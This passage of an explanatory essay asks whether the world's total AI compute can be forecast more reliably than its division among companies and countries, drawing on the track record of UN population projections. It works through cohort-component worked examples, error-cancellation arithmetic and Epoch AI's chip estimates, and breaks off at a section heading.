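# Forecasting total AI compute and forecasting who will hold it: what population forecasting suggests

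## What is being forecast, and how population forecasts are made

Population forecasters estimate how many people will live in the world and in each country at a later date. The United Nations has done this since 1951 and now publishes figures for 237 countries and areas up to 2100. AI forecasting is newer and less settled. Part of it concerns AI compute, the computing power that companies use to train, study and run AI models. Here too, people want figures for the whole world and for particular companies and countries.

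*Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review by the US National Research Council, reports that UN projections of the world's population in 2000 missed by at most 7 per cent, while some projections for single countries missed by more than 50 per cent. One reason is that migration changes the population of each country but not of the world. Computing power also moves between holders, as when one company rents its chips to another. If the comparison holds, a forecaster could be fairly confident about how much AI compute the world will have in a given year but quite unsure who will control it. This argument draws on work by demographers and by people who track AI hardware, and some of that work counts against it.

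### Total, shape and identity

The question of who will hold AI has three parts: how much there is in total, how unequally it is divided among the holders, and which holder has which share.

The total is the amount that all holders have combined. In the late 1990s the UN expected the world to have 8.9 billion people in 2050. For AI compute, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, by the end of 2025.

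The shape of the distribution is how unequal the shares are, regardless of who holds them. The two largest countries held 38 per cent of the world's people in 1995, and the UN's figures implied that the two largest in 2050 would hold 34 per cent. In AI, the five largest hyperscalers (cloud and data-centre companies) owned 71 per cent of compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

A forecast of who will hold AI compute names the holders and ranks them. The same UN projection had India ahead of China by 2050, and the United Nations' *New publications* page now lists a policy brief announcing that India has overtaken China. Holders of AI compute are hard to rank even for past years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI a median of 1.74 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind 1.58 million, but DeepMind's range is 1.0 to 2.5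 million, so either company may have been first.

A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about another. India and China could trade places without changing the combined share of the top two, and a forecaster who named the leader correctly could still be badly wrong about the size of the lead.

### The balancing equation

Demographers begin with a piece of bookkeeping:

next population = current population + births − deaths + net migration

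Net migration is the number of people who move in minus the number who move out. *Cohort-component population projections*, a teaching page from the International Union for the Scientific Study of Population (IUSSP), explains that people can join a population only by birth or by moving in, and can leave it only by death or by moving out. Moves between countries don't change the world's total population, so only births and deaths affect it.

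In April 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published population projections that show every term in the calculation. They start from 69.28 million people in the UK in mid-2024. Over ten years they add 6.40 million births, subtract 6.85 million deaths, add 7.28 million arrivals and subtract 5.10 million departures, which gives 71.01 million in mid-2034. Deaths exceed births, so all of the growth comes from migration. The previous projections gave 72.2 million for the same date. Between the two rounds, ONS cut its long-run assumption for net migration from 340,000 a year to 230,000 and slightly lowered its assumption about births per woman.

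### One step of the cohort-component method

The balancing equation leaves out age, but a country full of twenty-year-olds will have more births and fewer deaths than a country of the same size full of pensioners. The cohort-component method therefore applies the equation separately to each age group, or cohort. Edwin Cannan developed the method in 1895 (Keilman and Mazzuco, 2020, *Developments in Demographic Forecasting*), and the statistical agencies of many countries had accepted it by the 1930s. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* still uses it. The UN switched from five-year to one-year steps in 2022, but a five-year step is easier to follow on paper.

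A simple example is a world with two invented countries. Country A has a million people, few of them children, and Country B has 600,000, a third of them under ten. Three age groups, the last open-ended, are enough here. A real projection has many more and treats women and men separately.

The forecaster has to supply the death and birth rates. Suppose that over five years, 5 per cent of people aged 10 and over die in each country. In B, 5 per cent of children under five also die. All other children survive. For every 100 people aged 10 and over at the start, A has 5 births and B has 25.

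| Thousands of people | A at start | A after births and deaths | A after migration | B at start | B after births and deaths | B after migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–4 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Aged 5–9 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Aged 10 and over | 900 | 905 | 925 | 400 | 480 | 460 |
| All ages | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 600 | 675 | 655 |

Survivors move to the next age group, because a child aged 0–4 is aged 5–9 five years later. In B, 95,000 of the 100,000 youngest children survive and move into the 5–9 row. The 100,000 children who were already in that row join the 380,000 survivors of the oldest group, making 480,000 people aged 10 and over. The 400,000 people who were in the oldest group at the start have 100,000 babies, who fill the 0–4 row. The same procedure gives A 45,000 births and 45,000 deaths, so its population stays at a million.

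Then 20,000 people aged 10 and over move from B to A. The UN also adds migration at the end of each step. A finishes with 1,020,000 people and B with 655,000. Together they have 1,675,000, the same total as if nobody had moved. If 60,000 people had moved, A would have 1,060,000 and B 615,000, and the total would still be 1,675,000. The UN Population Division applies this rule in its projections by adjusting countries' figures until net migration across the world is zero in every year.

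Migration can still change the total later. If the 20,000 movers adopt A's birth rate, they will have 1,000 children in the next five years instead of the 5,000 they would have had at B's rate, so the two-country world will have 4,000 fewer people. The National Research Council describes such indirect effects on world population as small.

### Projections and forecasts

Everything in the table follows from the starting populations, the assumed rates and the 20,000 movers, and the method doesn't help forecasters choose any of them. Keilman and Mazzuco call the model pure accounting and say that setting the assumptions is largely an art. *Population projection tool*, by Bachler, Mersmann and Ritchie, shows that little of the difficulty lies in the arithmetic. It describes a deliberately simple version of the method that they built for the website Our World in Data. Using the UN's own assumptions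 about fertility, life expectancy and migration, this version gave results for 2100 that differed from the UN's by a median of 2.4 per cent across 237 countries and territories. The largest gaps were in very small territories and in places such as Qatar, where population depends heavily on migration. Bachler and colleagues point out that the test doesn't show whether the UN's assumptions will come true.

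Demographers therefore distinguish projections from forecasts. A projection works out what follows if certain assumptions hold. A forecast is a projection whose assumptions the forecaster considers realistic, so its result is what the forecaster expects to happen. In 1946 the US Social Security Administration prepared four population projections from different assumptions about births, deaths and migration. Stevenson, Clark and colleagues recall in *Don't Panic* that the actual population had passed even the highest projection by 1950, because the baby boom had begun. All four failed as forecasts, though they may have correctly worked out what followed from their assumptions.

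Agencies rely on the distinction between projections and forecasts, sometimes too much. ONS states that its figures are not forecasts. The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, dismisses this as "a distinction without difference", and it has a point, since ONS also recommends the figures as a basis for fiscal projections and for planning health and education services. A government that plans schools around a figure is treating it as likely. The National Research Council follows common usage and calls an agency's middle projection a forecast. The distinction does help in diagnosing errors, because when a projection misses, the cause is nearly always an assumed rate or a wrong starting figure.

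Writing on AI compute contains both projections and forecasts. Epoch AI gives what it calls a "naïve illustration" in which two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the world does. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 per cent within five. This is a projection, so readers can accept the result without believing the growth rates. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, is a forecast. It predicts that the world stock will reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, ten times the level of March 2025. It estimates the total first and then divides it among owners and users, so at least one AI forecast already separates the two tasks.

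### How errors add up, or cancel

Once a forecast's target date has arrived, demographers judge the forecast by its percentage error. They subtract the outcome from the forecast, divide by the outcome, and multiply by 100. A positive error means the forecast was too high.

There are two common ways to average such errors over many countries. The mean absolute percentage error ignores the signs, so an error of +10 per cent and one of −10 per cent average to 10. It measures how far off a typical country's forecast is. Bias keeps the signs, so the same two errors average to zero. It shows whether the forecasts as a group ran high or low. Here are three invented countries, with populations in millions:

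| Country | Forecast | Outcome | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 120 | 100 | +20 |
| Q | 85 | 100 | −15 |
| R | 196 | 200 | −2 |
| All three | 401 | 400 | +0.25 |

The mean absolute percentage error is 12.3 per cent, which is poor. The bias is +1 per cent, and the total is off by only a quarter of one per cent, because the forecast has 20 million too many people in P and 19 million too few in Q and R, and these errors nearly cancel. The bias differs slightly from the error in the total because it counts each country equally. If each country's error is weighted by its population, the average is exactly the error in the total, as the National Research Council notes.

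Now suppose the forecaster had been 10 per cent too high in every country. The mean absolute percentage error falls to 10 per cent, so the typical country forecast has improved, but the total is now also 10 per cent too high. A shared error like this does not cancel in the total, because it pushes every forecast in the same direction.

Mistakes about migration cannot be shared in this sense, provided the forecaster makes arrivals and departures balance. In the two-country world above, a forecaster who expected no migration would have put A about 2 per cent too low and B about 3 per cent too high, but would still have got the total right. One who overestimated births in both countries would have put the total too high. Forecasts of AI compute could contain either kind of error. If one company unexpectedly outbids another for the same chips, the forecast for the first will be too low and the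 forecast for the second too high. An unforeseen factory bottleneck that held back every chip maker would make forecasts too high for nearly all holders.

### What AI compute is and what it means to hold it

AI models run on specialised processors, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. These chips do enormous amounts of arithmetic. One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP (a floating-point operation), and researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP.

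A stock of chips is measured by its combined speed, because chips differ so much in speed that a plain count would mislead. Epoch AI therefore converts each type into H100-equivalents. It divides the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI, by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The H100's peak rate is 1,979 trillion of these operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). This rate can be used to convert H100-equivalents into total operations. For example, 10,000 H100s working at full speed for 100 days would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, though real workloads run below the peak.

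There is no census of chips, so Epoch AI builds its world total from chip makers' earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage. For OpenAI, it starts from the electrical power the company said it was using, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and works out how many chips of the kinds then on sale that power would run. The world total also depends on whether it counts chips sold or chips in use, because chips take time to install. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the working stock at 16 million if chips enter use three months after sale, and at 12 million if they take six months.

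Holding compute can mean owning chips or using them, and the two definitions give different rankings. Epoch AI's ownership figures count rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than any other company, but its AI laboratory, DeepMind, probably used less than half of that. The rest went to cloud customers and other Google products. Epoch's category for China covers companies based there, so it does not show where their chips are located or what the Chinese government controls.

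In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents owned by its competitor xAI. The deal shifted the use of a large block of compute from one developer to another without changing who owned it or adding to the world's stock of chips. Similarly, the 20,000 people who left B for A in the table above changed the population of each but not the total.

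Having a capable model is also different from having compute. Epoch describes the five developers with the most compute as "not necessarily the leaders in model quality", and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) mentions leading Chinese laboratories as examples of developers that compete globally with fewer resources. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer still has its model after others download it, whereas xAI gives up the use of its chips when it rents out a data centre. Gains and losses of capability therefore need not sum to zero, and the balancing equation does not apply to capability.

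## The case for separating totals from holders: the population record

AI forecasters have only a few years of results to check their forecasts against. Demographers have published world projections since the 1950s, so enough target dates have passed to test whether totals are easier to forecast than their parts.

### Forty years of world projections

In 1958 the UN projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. By 1998 it put the figure at 6.06 billion, which made the earlier projection 3.6 per cent too high. The National Research Council's *The Accuracy of Past Projections* (2000) makes the same comparison for later UN projections. The average error was 2.8 per cent. The smallest was 1 per cent, for the 1996 projection, and the largest was 7 per cent, for the 1968 projection. No other error exceeded 4 per cent, and some national censuses may miss that share of the population.

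This test slightly favoured the UN. The 6.06 billion was itself a forecast, made two years ahead by the same agency that produced the 1996 projection that scored so well. The series also begins just after the UN's worst projections. Keilman's *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* (1998) examined twelve forecasts with starting years from 1950 to 1985. The first two started with too few people and projected too little growth, partly because the UN had underestimated China's population by 100 million. World totals became easy to forecast only after China's 1953 census exposed the mistake, and the 1958 projection was the first to do well. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) cites a later study by Keilman, which found that projections from the 1950s were often wrong by more than 10 per cent.

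Keilman found that the UN's world forecasts kept improving, though the later ones had fewer years in which to go wrong. The 1958 projection missed the world birth rate by an average of 5.5 births a year per thousand people, the 1968 one by 2.3, and those of the 1980s by less than one. When the National Research Council compared projections of equal length, it found only weak signs of improvement after the early 1970s.

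### The same test for single countries

For countries, the National Research Council's *Accuracy of Population Projections from the 1970s to the 1990s* (2000) covers nine sets of forecasts made between 1972 and 1994. Four came from the UN, four from the World Bank and one from the US Census Bureau. Most sets give populations at five-year intervals up to 2000, though a few leave some dates out. The researchers compared the figures with the UN's 1998 estimates. They counted every country equally and averaged the errors by how far ahead the forecasters had been looking. All figures here are percentages:

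| Years ahead | Average error, ignoring sign | Bias | Average error with correct starting populations | Average error if recent growth rates had simply continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 3.4 | 10.4 | 14.5 |
| 25 | 14.2 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| 30 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 15.6 | 22.6 |

The last column uses a deliberately crude method that assumes each country keeps growing at the rate of the previous five years. The researchers gave this method the correct starting populations, so it should be compared with the column to its left. The professional forecasters hardly beat it five years ahead, but their error was about a third smaller thirty years ahead. Short population forecasts succeed mainly because populations change slowly and steadily, and knowledge about births and deaths helps more in longer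 forecasts.

Projections for some countries were far less accurate than the average. Ten years ahead, projections for eight countries in ten were within 10 per cent of the later estimate. Thirty years ahead, projections were more than 30 per cent too high for one country in ten and more than 20 per cent too low for another one in ten. These large errors pull the mean error above the median, which was about 12 per cent at thirty years.

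Wars and other upheavals caused some of the largest errors. The National Research Council uses the term "demographic quake" for a change of at least 2.5 percentage points in a country's annual growth rate from one five-year period to the next. About two dozen countries had one between 1970 and 2000, including Kuwait, which Iraq invaded, and Liberia and Bosnia-Herzegovina, which had civil wars. Errors for these countries were two to three times as large as for others. But leaving them out lowers the average error by only one or two percentage points, so most of the error in country forecasts came from more ordinary causes.

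### How much of the gap comes from small countries

In *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections*, Bulatao reanalysed seven of the nine sets of forecasts. He reports that in projections 5 to 15 years ahead, the average error for countries was seven or eight times the error for the world.

That ratio makes the advantage of the total look larger than it is, because the country average gives Djibouti the same weight as China. Projections made twenty years ahead were off by an average of 19 per cent for countries with fewer than a million people, but by only 4 per cent for countries with 100 million or more, which is close to the accuracy of the world projections. The National Research Council notes that forecasters take special care with the largest countries and sometimes leave out the smallest. The countries with 100 million people or more also held about 60 per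 cent of the world's population, so good forecasts for them did much to make the world total accurate.

This complicates any lesson for AI compute, because five companies owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025. If size also makes compute forecasts more accurate, forecasts for those five might be nearly as good as forecasts of the total. But large companies' compute may be less stable than large countries' populations. Migration rarely changes the population of a very large country by much, whereas one contract gave Anthropic the use of about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

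India's states suggest that a large population is not enough to make a projection accurate. *Population projections and their track record* (Pramit Bhattacharya and Nandlal Mishra, Data for India, 2024) compares projections made five or six years before a census with the census count. Over the past three censuses, the UN's projections for India as a whole missed by one percentage point or less, and those of India's Registrar General by one or two points. But the Registrar General's 2006 projections for 2011 were 6.5 per cent too low for Tamil Nadu and 6.1 per cent too low for Bihar, both among the 12 most populous states. The same office has overestimated the population of the state of Kerala since the 1980s.

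The Indian comparison is in one way cleaner than a comparison between countries, because the same office made the state and national projections from the same census. But nobody has yet published independent research on why its projections for some states were wrong. Migration is an obvious possible explanation, since people move more freely between Indian states than between countries, but Bhattacharya and Mishra don't offer evidence for it. The Kerala projections erred in the same direction for decades, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone, so the error must have some lasting cause.

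### Later checks and the newest projections

More recent evaluations of projections of the world total have had similar results. Our World in Data compared UN projections going back to 1968 with the UN's latest estimates for years up to 2020. Most were within 1 or 2 per cent, and none was off by more than 5 per cent. For example, the 1968 projection for 1980 was 4.46 billion people, and the latest estimate for that year is 4.44 billion.

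The 5 per cent limit is not quite consistent with the 7 per cent error that the National Research Council found in the 1968 projection for 2000. The two comparisons used UN estimates published more than twenty years apart, which may explain part of the difference. When errors are this small, it matters which population estimate is used. The UN and the US Census Bureau, for example, differ by about 0.8 per cent on the world's population in 2023.

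Forecasts for 2100 are much less settled. In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people by then, with the number still rising. In 2022 it expected a peak of 10.4 billion in the 2080s. Its newest revision, from 2024, projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2100 figure is 700 million, or 6 per cent, lower than the UN had expected a decade earlier, according to the United Nations' *One in four people globally live in a country…* (2024).

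A change of 6 per cent is small for a forecast so far ahead, and the new figure is well within the range of 9.4 to 12.7 billion that Buettner (2020), in *World Population Prospects*, gives alongside the 10.9 billion. But the UN Population Division has reversed its view on whether the world's population will peak this century. It now puts the probability at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent ten years before.

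*Demographic Delusions* (O'Sullivan, 2023) argues the opposite, that world population growth is exceeding most projections. A forecast can be close on the total but far off on growth. If a forecaster expects a population of 100 million to reach 110 million and it reaches 108 million, the forecast of the total is less than 2 per cent too high, but the forecast of growth is 25 per cent too high. Much of the accuracy of world projections comes from counting people who were already alive when forecasters made the projections.

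### Why the total did better

The National Research Council gives three reasons why world projections have been accurate. Errors for different countries partly cancelled, populations turn over slowly, and demographers have become fairly good at predicting broad trends in births and deaths. It adds in a footnote that the world total has no migration error if the forecaster makes net migration sum to zero across countries.

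Slow turnover and predictable births and deaths help forecasts of both world and country populations, so they don't explain why the total is easier to forecast than the parts. The total is easier mostly because errors in the country forecasts partly cancel when added together and because migration between countries doesn't change the world total, as the National Research Council also concluded.

The forecasts that Bulatao studied contain 27 world projections for various dates. Errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out, so these projections were on average only 0.4 per cent too high. Projections for China were nearly always too low, while those for Nigeria were too high because they started from an overestimate of its population. Projections for countries with between 10 and 99 million people were too high as a group, and those for the largest countries were too low.

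A few countries produced most of these offsetting errors. In a typical forecast, the three largest overestimates and the three largest underestimates made up about half of all the error. China, India, Nigeria and the United States together accounted for almost 40 per cent. Because so few errors are large, how well they cancel out depends partly on luck. Correcting the figure for China but not Nigeria could have made the world total less accurate. Bulatao writes that forecasters "remain at the mercy of unpredictable tradeoffs" between errors in different countries.

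Errors also offset each other within countries, so a projection of a country's total population can be more accurate than the assumptions behind it. Forecasters who expected too many births often expected too many deaths too, because they had underestimated how fast the country was developing. Of the projections Bulatao examined, 41 per cent overestimated both births and deaths, and another 20 per cent underestimated both. The typical country projection was 7 per cent out, but it would have been 13 per cent out if errors in births, deaths, migration and starting population had not offset each other.

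Slow turnover gives forecasters a different kind of help. The World Bank expected in 1998 that about half of the people then alive would still be living in 2050, when they would make up a third of the population. The ages of living people also say a good deal about how many children there will be. Demographers call the resulting growth momentum, and a small invented country shows how it works. Everyone there lives to 90. Past generations had more children than they had members, but from now on each will have exactly as many children as members:

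| Millions of people | Today | In 30 years | In 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Aged 30–59 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Aged 60–89 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| All ages | 60 | 80 | 90 |

The population still grows by half even though no generation born from now on is larger than its parents', because today's large young generation and its children replace smaller, older generations. A forecaster who knows the ages of people alive today can predict most of this growth. *The problem with 'too many'*, from the UN's population fund (UNFPA), attributes most of the world's expected growth up to 2050 to momentum, and adds that government efforts to reduce births would do little to slow growth before then.

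Births and deaths have been harder to predict than the forecasting record for population totals suggests. According to the National Research Council, country forecasts looking five years ahead were wrong on average by 0.4 children per woman and 2.3 years of life expectancy. For forecasts looking twenty years ahead, the errors were 0.8 children per woman and about four years of life expectancy. The forecasts usually got the broad direction right, though. UN projections starting from 1965 put world life expectancy in the late 1980s at 62.5 years, and Keilman gives the actual figure as 63.0. Projections starting from 1970 and 1975 were less accurate, even though they looked less far ahead. Turning points in fertility are harder to foresee and are a main reason every projection in the National Research Council's series overestimated the world's population in 2000.

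Unlike births and deaths, migration can change direction abruptly, and forecasters often got the direction wrong. In country projections 10 to 30 years ahead, the National Research Council attributes between 25 and 32 per cent of the variation in error to migration. Bulatao, using another method, gives migration a somewhat smaller share but still ranks it about equal to fertility. Migration between countries adds up to zero worldwide, so this large source of country error is absent from the world total by definition, whereas the errors for China and Nigeria cancelled by luck.

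The National Research Council's findings support having more confidence in the total than in the parts, but they don't show that a forecaster should estimate the total first and then divide it up, as AI 2027 does with compute. The agencies in these studies projected each country and then added up the results. The Council thought a direct projection of the world total was unlikely to do as well, but it had no data to test this.

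### Errors in the starting data

Forecasters can also be wrong about the present. The National Research Council found that the average country projection began with a population about 3 per cent too high or too low. Between 1951 and 1996, the UN also revised its estimate of the world's 1950 population seventeen times in its yearbooks. The largest single surprise of recent decades was Nigeria's 1991 census. Keilman recalls that demographers expected it to count 123 million people, but it counted 88 million.

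Errors in the starting figures matter most in short forecasts. They explain at least 60 per cent of the bias in country projections five years ahead, about 40 per cent at ten years, 20 per cent at twenty and 10 per cent at thirty. Over longer periods, errors in the assumed trends accumulate and become the larger problem.

A forecaster also needs the current birth, death and migration rates, which may be wrong. Bulatao found that errors in the starting rates and starting populations together accounted for more than half of all error in projections of up to 25 years. By this measure, knowing current conditions matters at least as much as predicting how they will change.

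The National Research Council recalculated the errors in country projections as if each projection had begun with the right population. This halved the average error at five years, but about a third of the individual projections became less accurate, because the wrong starting figure had been offsetting another mistake.

The UN's starting data for the world have improved since its first projections. Keilman found that by the 1980s, the UN's starting figures for nearly every age group in the world were within 1 per cent of later estimates. The 2024 revision draws on 1,910 censuses, 79 more than the previous revision, according to the research organisation IISD. But censuses go out of date. India's 2021 census had still not begun when Data for India reviewed the projections in November 2024, so forecasters were using the 2011 count.

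### What would have to be true of AI compute

None of these demographers was writing about computers. Applying their reasons to AI gives a hypothesis, and each part of it could fail.

Population forecasts are more reliable because many of the people they count are already alive. Chips already in service add little reliability to a forecast of total compute while the stock grows quickly. AI 2027 forecasts that the world's compute will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. Even if every chip kept working, those in service at the start would provide only a tenth of the total less than three years later. People alive in 1998, by contrast, would still make up a third of the population after half a century.

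Most of the predictability would therefore have to come from chip factories. If companies plan factories years ahead and those factories limit how many chips anyone can make, a forecaster could estimate future production from present plans, much as demographers estimate future births from the number of girls alive today. Companies would also have to finish the factories on time and keep them busy. The forecaster would still need to predict how much faster each new generation of chips will be and how soon owners will retire old ones, and these trends would have to be about as steady as those in births and deaths.

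Transfers between owners would correspond to migration, because by definition neither changes the world total. Rentals, such as Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, also leave the total unchanged, provided that nobody counts the same chip for both its owner and its user.

Newly made chips are a harder case, because the effect of a forecasting mistake depends on what limits supply. If factories are already making all they can, a company that outbids its rivals changes the shares but not the total. If chip makers can expand to meet demand, a forecaster who underestimates one company's orders will also underestimate the total.

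Errors about different companies would also have to point in different directions, as the errors about China and Nigeria did. A handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute, so there are few large errors to offset each other. These companies buy from many of the same suppliers, so a surprise at one supplier could affect several forecasts at once.

Finally, forecasters would need to know how much compute each holder has today. The average country projection started from a population figure that was about 3 per cent off. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ran from more than a third below its median estimate to more than half above it. If other companies' figures are as uncertain, forecasts of their holdings a year or two ahead could be wrong mainly because of errors in the starting data.

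## The case that totals are no safer

The UN's world population projections did well partly because its errors for different countries offset each other. Errors don't offset each other when forecasters make the same mistake about most countries. AI compute may be more exposed to this problem than population is, because the companies that own most of it are all spending on the same boom.

### When forecasters make the same mistake everywhere

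American demographers of the 1930s saw low birth rates and assumed they would last. They projected a slowly growing, rapidly ageing country, but the baby boom followed. In a brief reprinted by The Society Pages (2025), Stevenson and colleagues write that projections from the 1930s and 1940s predicted the later population "quite poorly". In *The Future Has No Data*, the historian Nils Gilman writes that some of the country's leading demographers wrote a report for the Census Bureau in 1947 with no hint of the boom, which had already begun.

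Births also surged in Canada, Australia and much of Western Europe. A forecaster who expected low fertility in all of these countries would have gained little by adding the forecasts together. Forecasters in different places are prone to the same mistake because nobody can tell at first whether a rise in births will last. The end of the boom was just as hard to recognise. US fertility peaked around 1957, but Gilman recalls that alarm about overpopulation was still growing a decade later.

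In many countries at once, birth rates are falling faster than the UN expected. Comelli, in *Anticipated demographic collapse turns the tables on development*, reports that Colombia had 510,000 births in a recent year, about 30 per cent fewer than the UN had forecast. In 2024 births were also below forecast in Turkey, Iran and Azerbaijan. The UN expected 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but there were 230,000, according to a comparison by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times cited in *Why has the number of births declined everywhere, all at once?* The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde told The Pennsylvania Gazette that fertility had dropped "much faster than anyone anticipated". According to Comelli, he calculates that the world's population will peak at around 9 billion in 2054, thirty years earlier than the UN expects.

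A defender of the split can reply that errors in forecasting births change a population total slowly. South Korea and Colombia together had about 340,000 fewer births than the UN forecast, out of roughly 130 million worldwide. If the UN overestimated births by 10 per cent in every country for ten years, the world would have about 130 million fewer people than projected. That is an error of only about 1.5 per cent, because most people who will be alive in ten years have already been born.

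This reply doesn't work for AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year was new. A forecaster who overestimated new chips by 10 per cent everywhere would have put the total almost 7 per cent too high after one year.

Forecasters can also rely on the same bad data. Many poor countries don't keep full records of births and deaths, so demographers rely on the Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme that went offline in 2025 when the US government dismantled its aid agency. *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), an article from the campaign group The Overpopulation Project, reports that the International Union for the Scientific Study of Population is reviving the programme but that aid cuts will probably make surveys less frequent. The UN has postponed its next projections to 2027, partly because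 of the cuts. If surveys become less frequent, the starting figures for many countries will become less reliable at the same time.

### Rival projections for 2100

Experts who start from much the same data can still disagree about a distant total. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published its own projections in 2020. The Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna has published three sets, most recently with IIASA, an Austrian research institute. Here they are beside two editions of the UN's:

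| Projection | Peak population | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wittgenstein Centre, 2013 | 9.4 billion in 2070 | 8.9 billion |
| Wittgenstein Centre, 2018 | 9.7 billion in 2070 | 9.3 billion |
| UN, 2019 | None before 2100 | 10.9 billion |
| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 billion in 2064 | 8.8 billion |
| Wittgenstein Centre, 2023 | 10.1 billion in 2080 | 9.9 billion |
| UN, 2024 | 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s | 10.2 billion |

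IHME's central figure was below 9.4 billion, the bottom of the UN's 2019 range. The UN had put the chance of an outcome outside that range at one in twenty.

Most of the disagreement came from one assumption. The IHME paper, *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* (Vollset, Goren and colleagues, 2020), attributes two-thirds of the gap to countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number that keeps a population stable in the long run. The UN expected fertility in all these countries to move towards about 1.75. It based this on countries where fertility had recovered, and left out several where it had not, including Thailand, Greece and South Korea. The other third of the gap came from faster declines in fertility in sub-Saharan Africa.

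Vollset and colleagues at IHME suspected that some of the recoveries reflected only a change in when women had children. When women start having children later, annual births first fall and then rise again, even if each woman ends up with the same number. IHME therefore forecast how many children women have had by age 50. Between 1965 and 2017, the usual yearly measure of fertility rose in 29 per cent of the observations from low-fertility countries, but the number of children per woman by age 50 rose in only 14 per cent. If IHME is right, the UN's assumption made its projections too high for China, India and dozens of other countries at the same time.

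IHME's own ranges show how little adding countries together may help over such a long period. The table covers the world and the five countries that IHME expects to be the largest in 2100:

| | Central projection for 2100, millions | 95 per cent range, relative to the central projection |
|---|---|---|
| World | 8,790 | −22% to +34% |
| Nigeria | 791 | −25% to +34% |
| United States | 336 | −26% to +36% |
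| India | 1,090 | −34% to +57% |
| Pakistan | 248 | −39% to +72% |
| China | 732 | −38% to +105% |

The world's range is the narrowest, but only by a small margin. If forecast errors for different countries were unrelated, it would be far narrower than the range for Nigeria or the United States.

The rival totals have since moved closer together, which gives a defender of the split some encouragement. The UN has lowered its projection for 2100 and the Wittgenstein Centre has raised its own by about a billion, which has narrowed the gap from about 2 billion people to about 300 million. IIASA attributes the increase to lower death rates and a slower fall in fertility in countries where it is still high, so not every recent surprise has been in the same direction as Colombia's. Our World in Data likewise found that the UN's 2024 revision lowered the projections for Asia, Africa and Latin America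 but raised those for Europe and North America. Still, agreement between forecasters is weak evidence that they are right. If Fernández-Villaverde is correct, both projections are now too high.

### Forecasting births to women who are not yet born

Gilman has a more basic objection to long projections. The population in 2100 will depend on how many children women have in the 2060s, 2070s and 2080s. Most of those women are not yet born, so demographers can't survey or observe them. Gilman believes forecasters fill the gap with their own beliefs about women, culture and development, and that projections more than a generation ahead "aren't scientific forecasts". For example, demographers long expected every country to settle at around 2.1 children per woman, but South Korea is now at about 0.75.

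Contrary to Gilman's claim, some evidence does bear on what these women will do. Vollset and colleagues found that women's education and access to contraception accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the number of children women had, across countries and over 48 years. But forecasters who use this relationship still have to predict both, and assume that women born decades from now will respond to them in the same way.

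Some demographers avoid the problem by offering projections rather than forecasts, as *Long-term population projections* does for several possible paths of fertility. This is a fair answer to Gilman, but it doesn't show that totals are predictable, because the result depends so heavily on the path fertility takes. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes four scenarios. The highest has 1.6 times as many people as the lowest in 2100, and 16 times as many in 2300.

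The better reply is that population projections are more reliable over shorter periods. Gilman accepts that they are credible for five, ten and perhaps twenty years ahead. Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and the UN's 2024 Population Projections* quotes a UN estimate that momentum accounts for 79 per cent of the growth expected by 2054. The UN's revisions have also been much smaller for nearer dates. In 2019 it lowered its world figure for 2050 by 37 million, or 0.4 per cent, and its figure for 2100 by 309 million, or almost 3 per cent, according to The Economist's *The UN revises down its population forecasts*.

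Even for 2100, one of Gilman's main examples supports the split. The UN once expected Nigeria to have 800 million people by then and now expects 477 million, a cut of 40 per cent. Its world figure fell by only 6 per cent in ten years. The UN and IHME also disagree much more about Nigeria than about the world total. IHME's projection is two-thirds higher than the UN's current one for Nigeria and 14 per cent lower for the world.

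### How many holders it takes for errors to cancel

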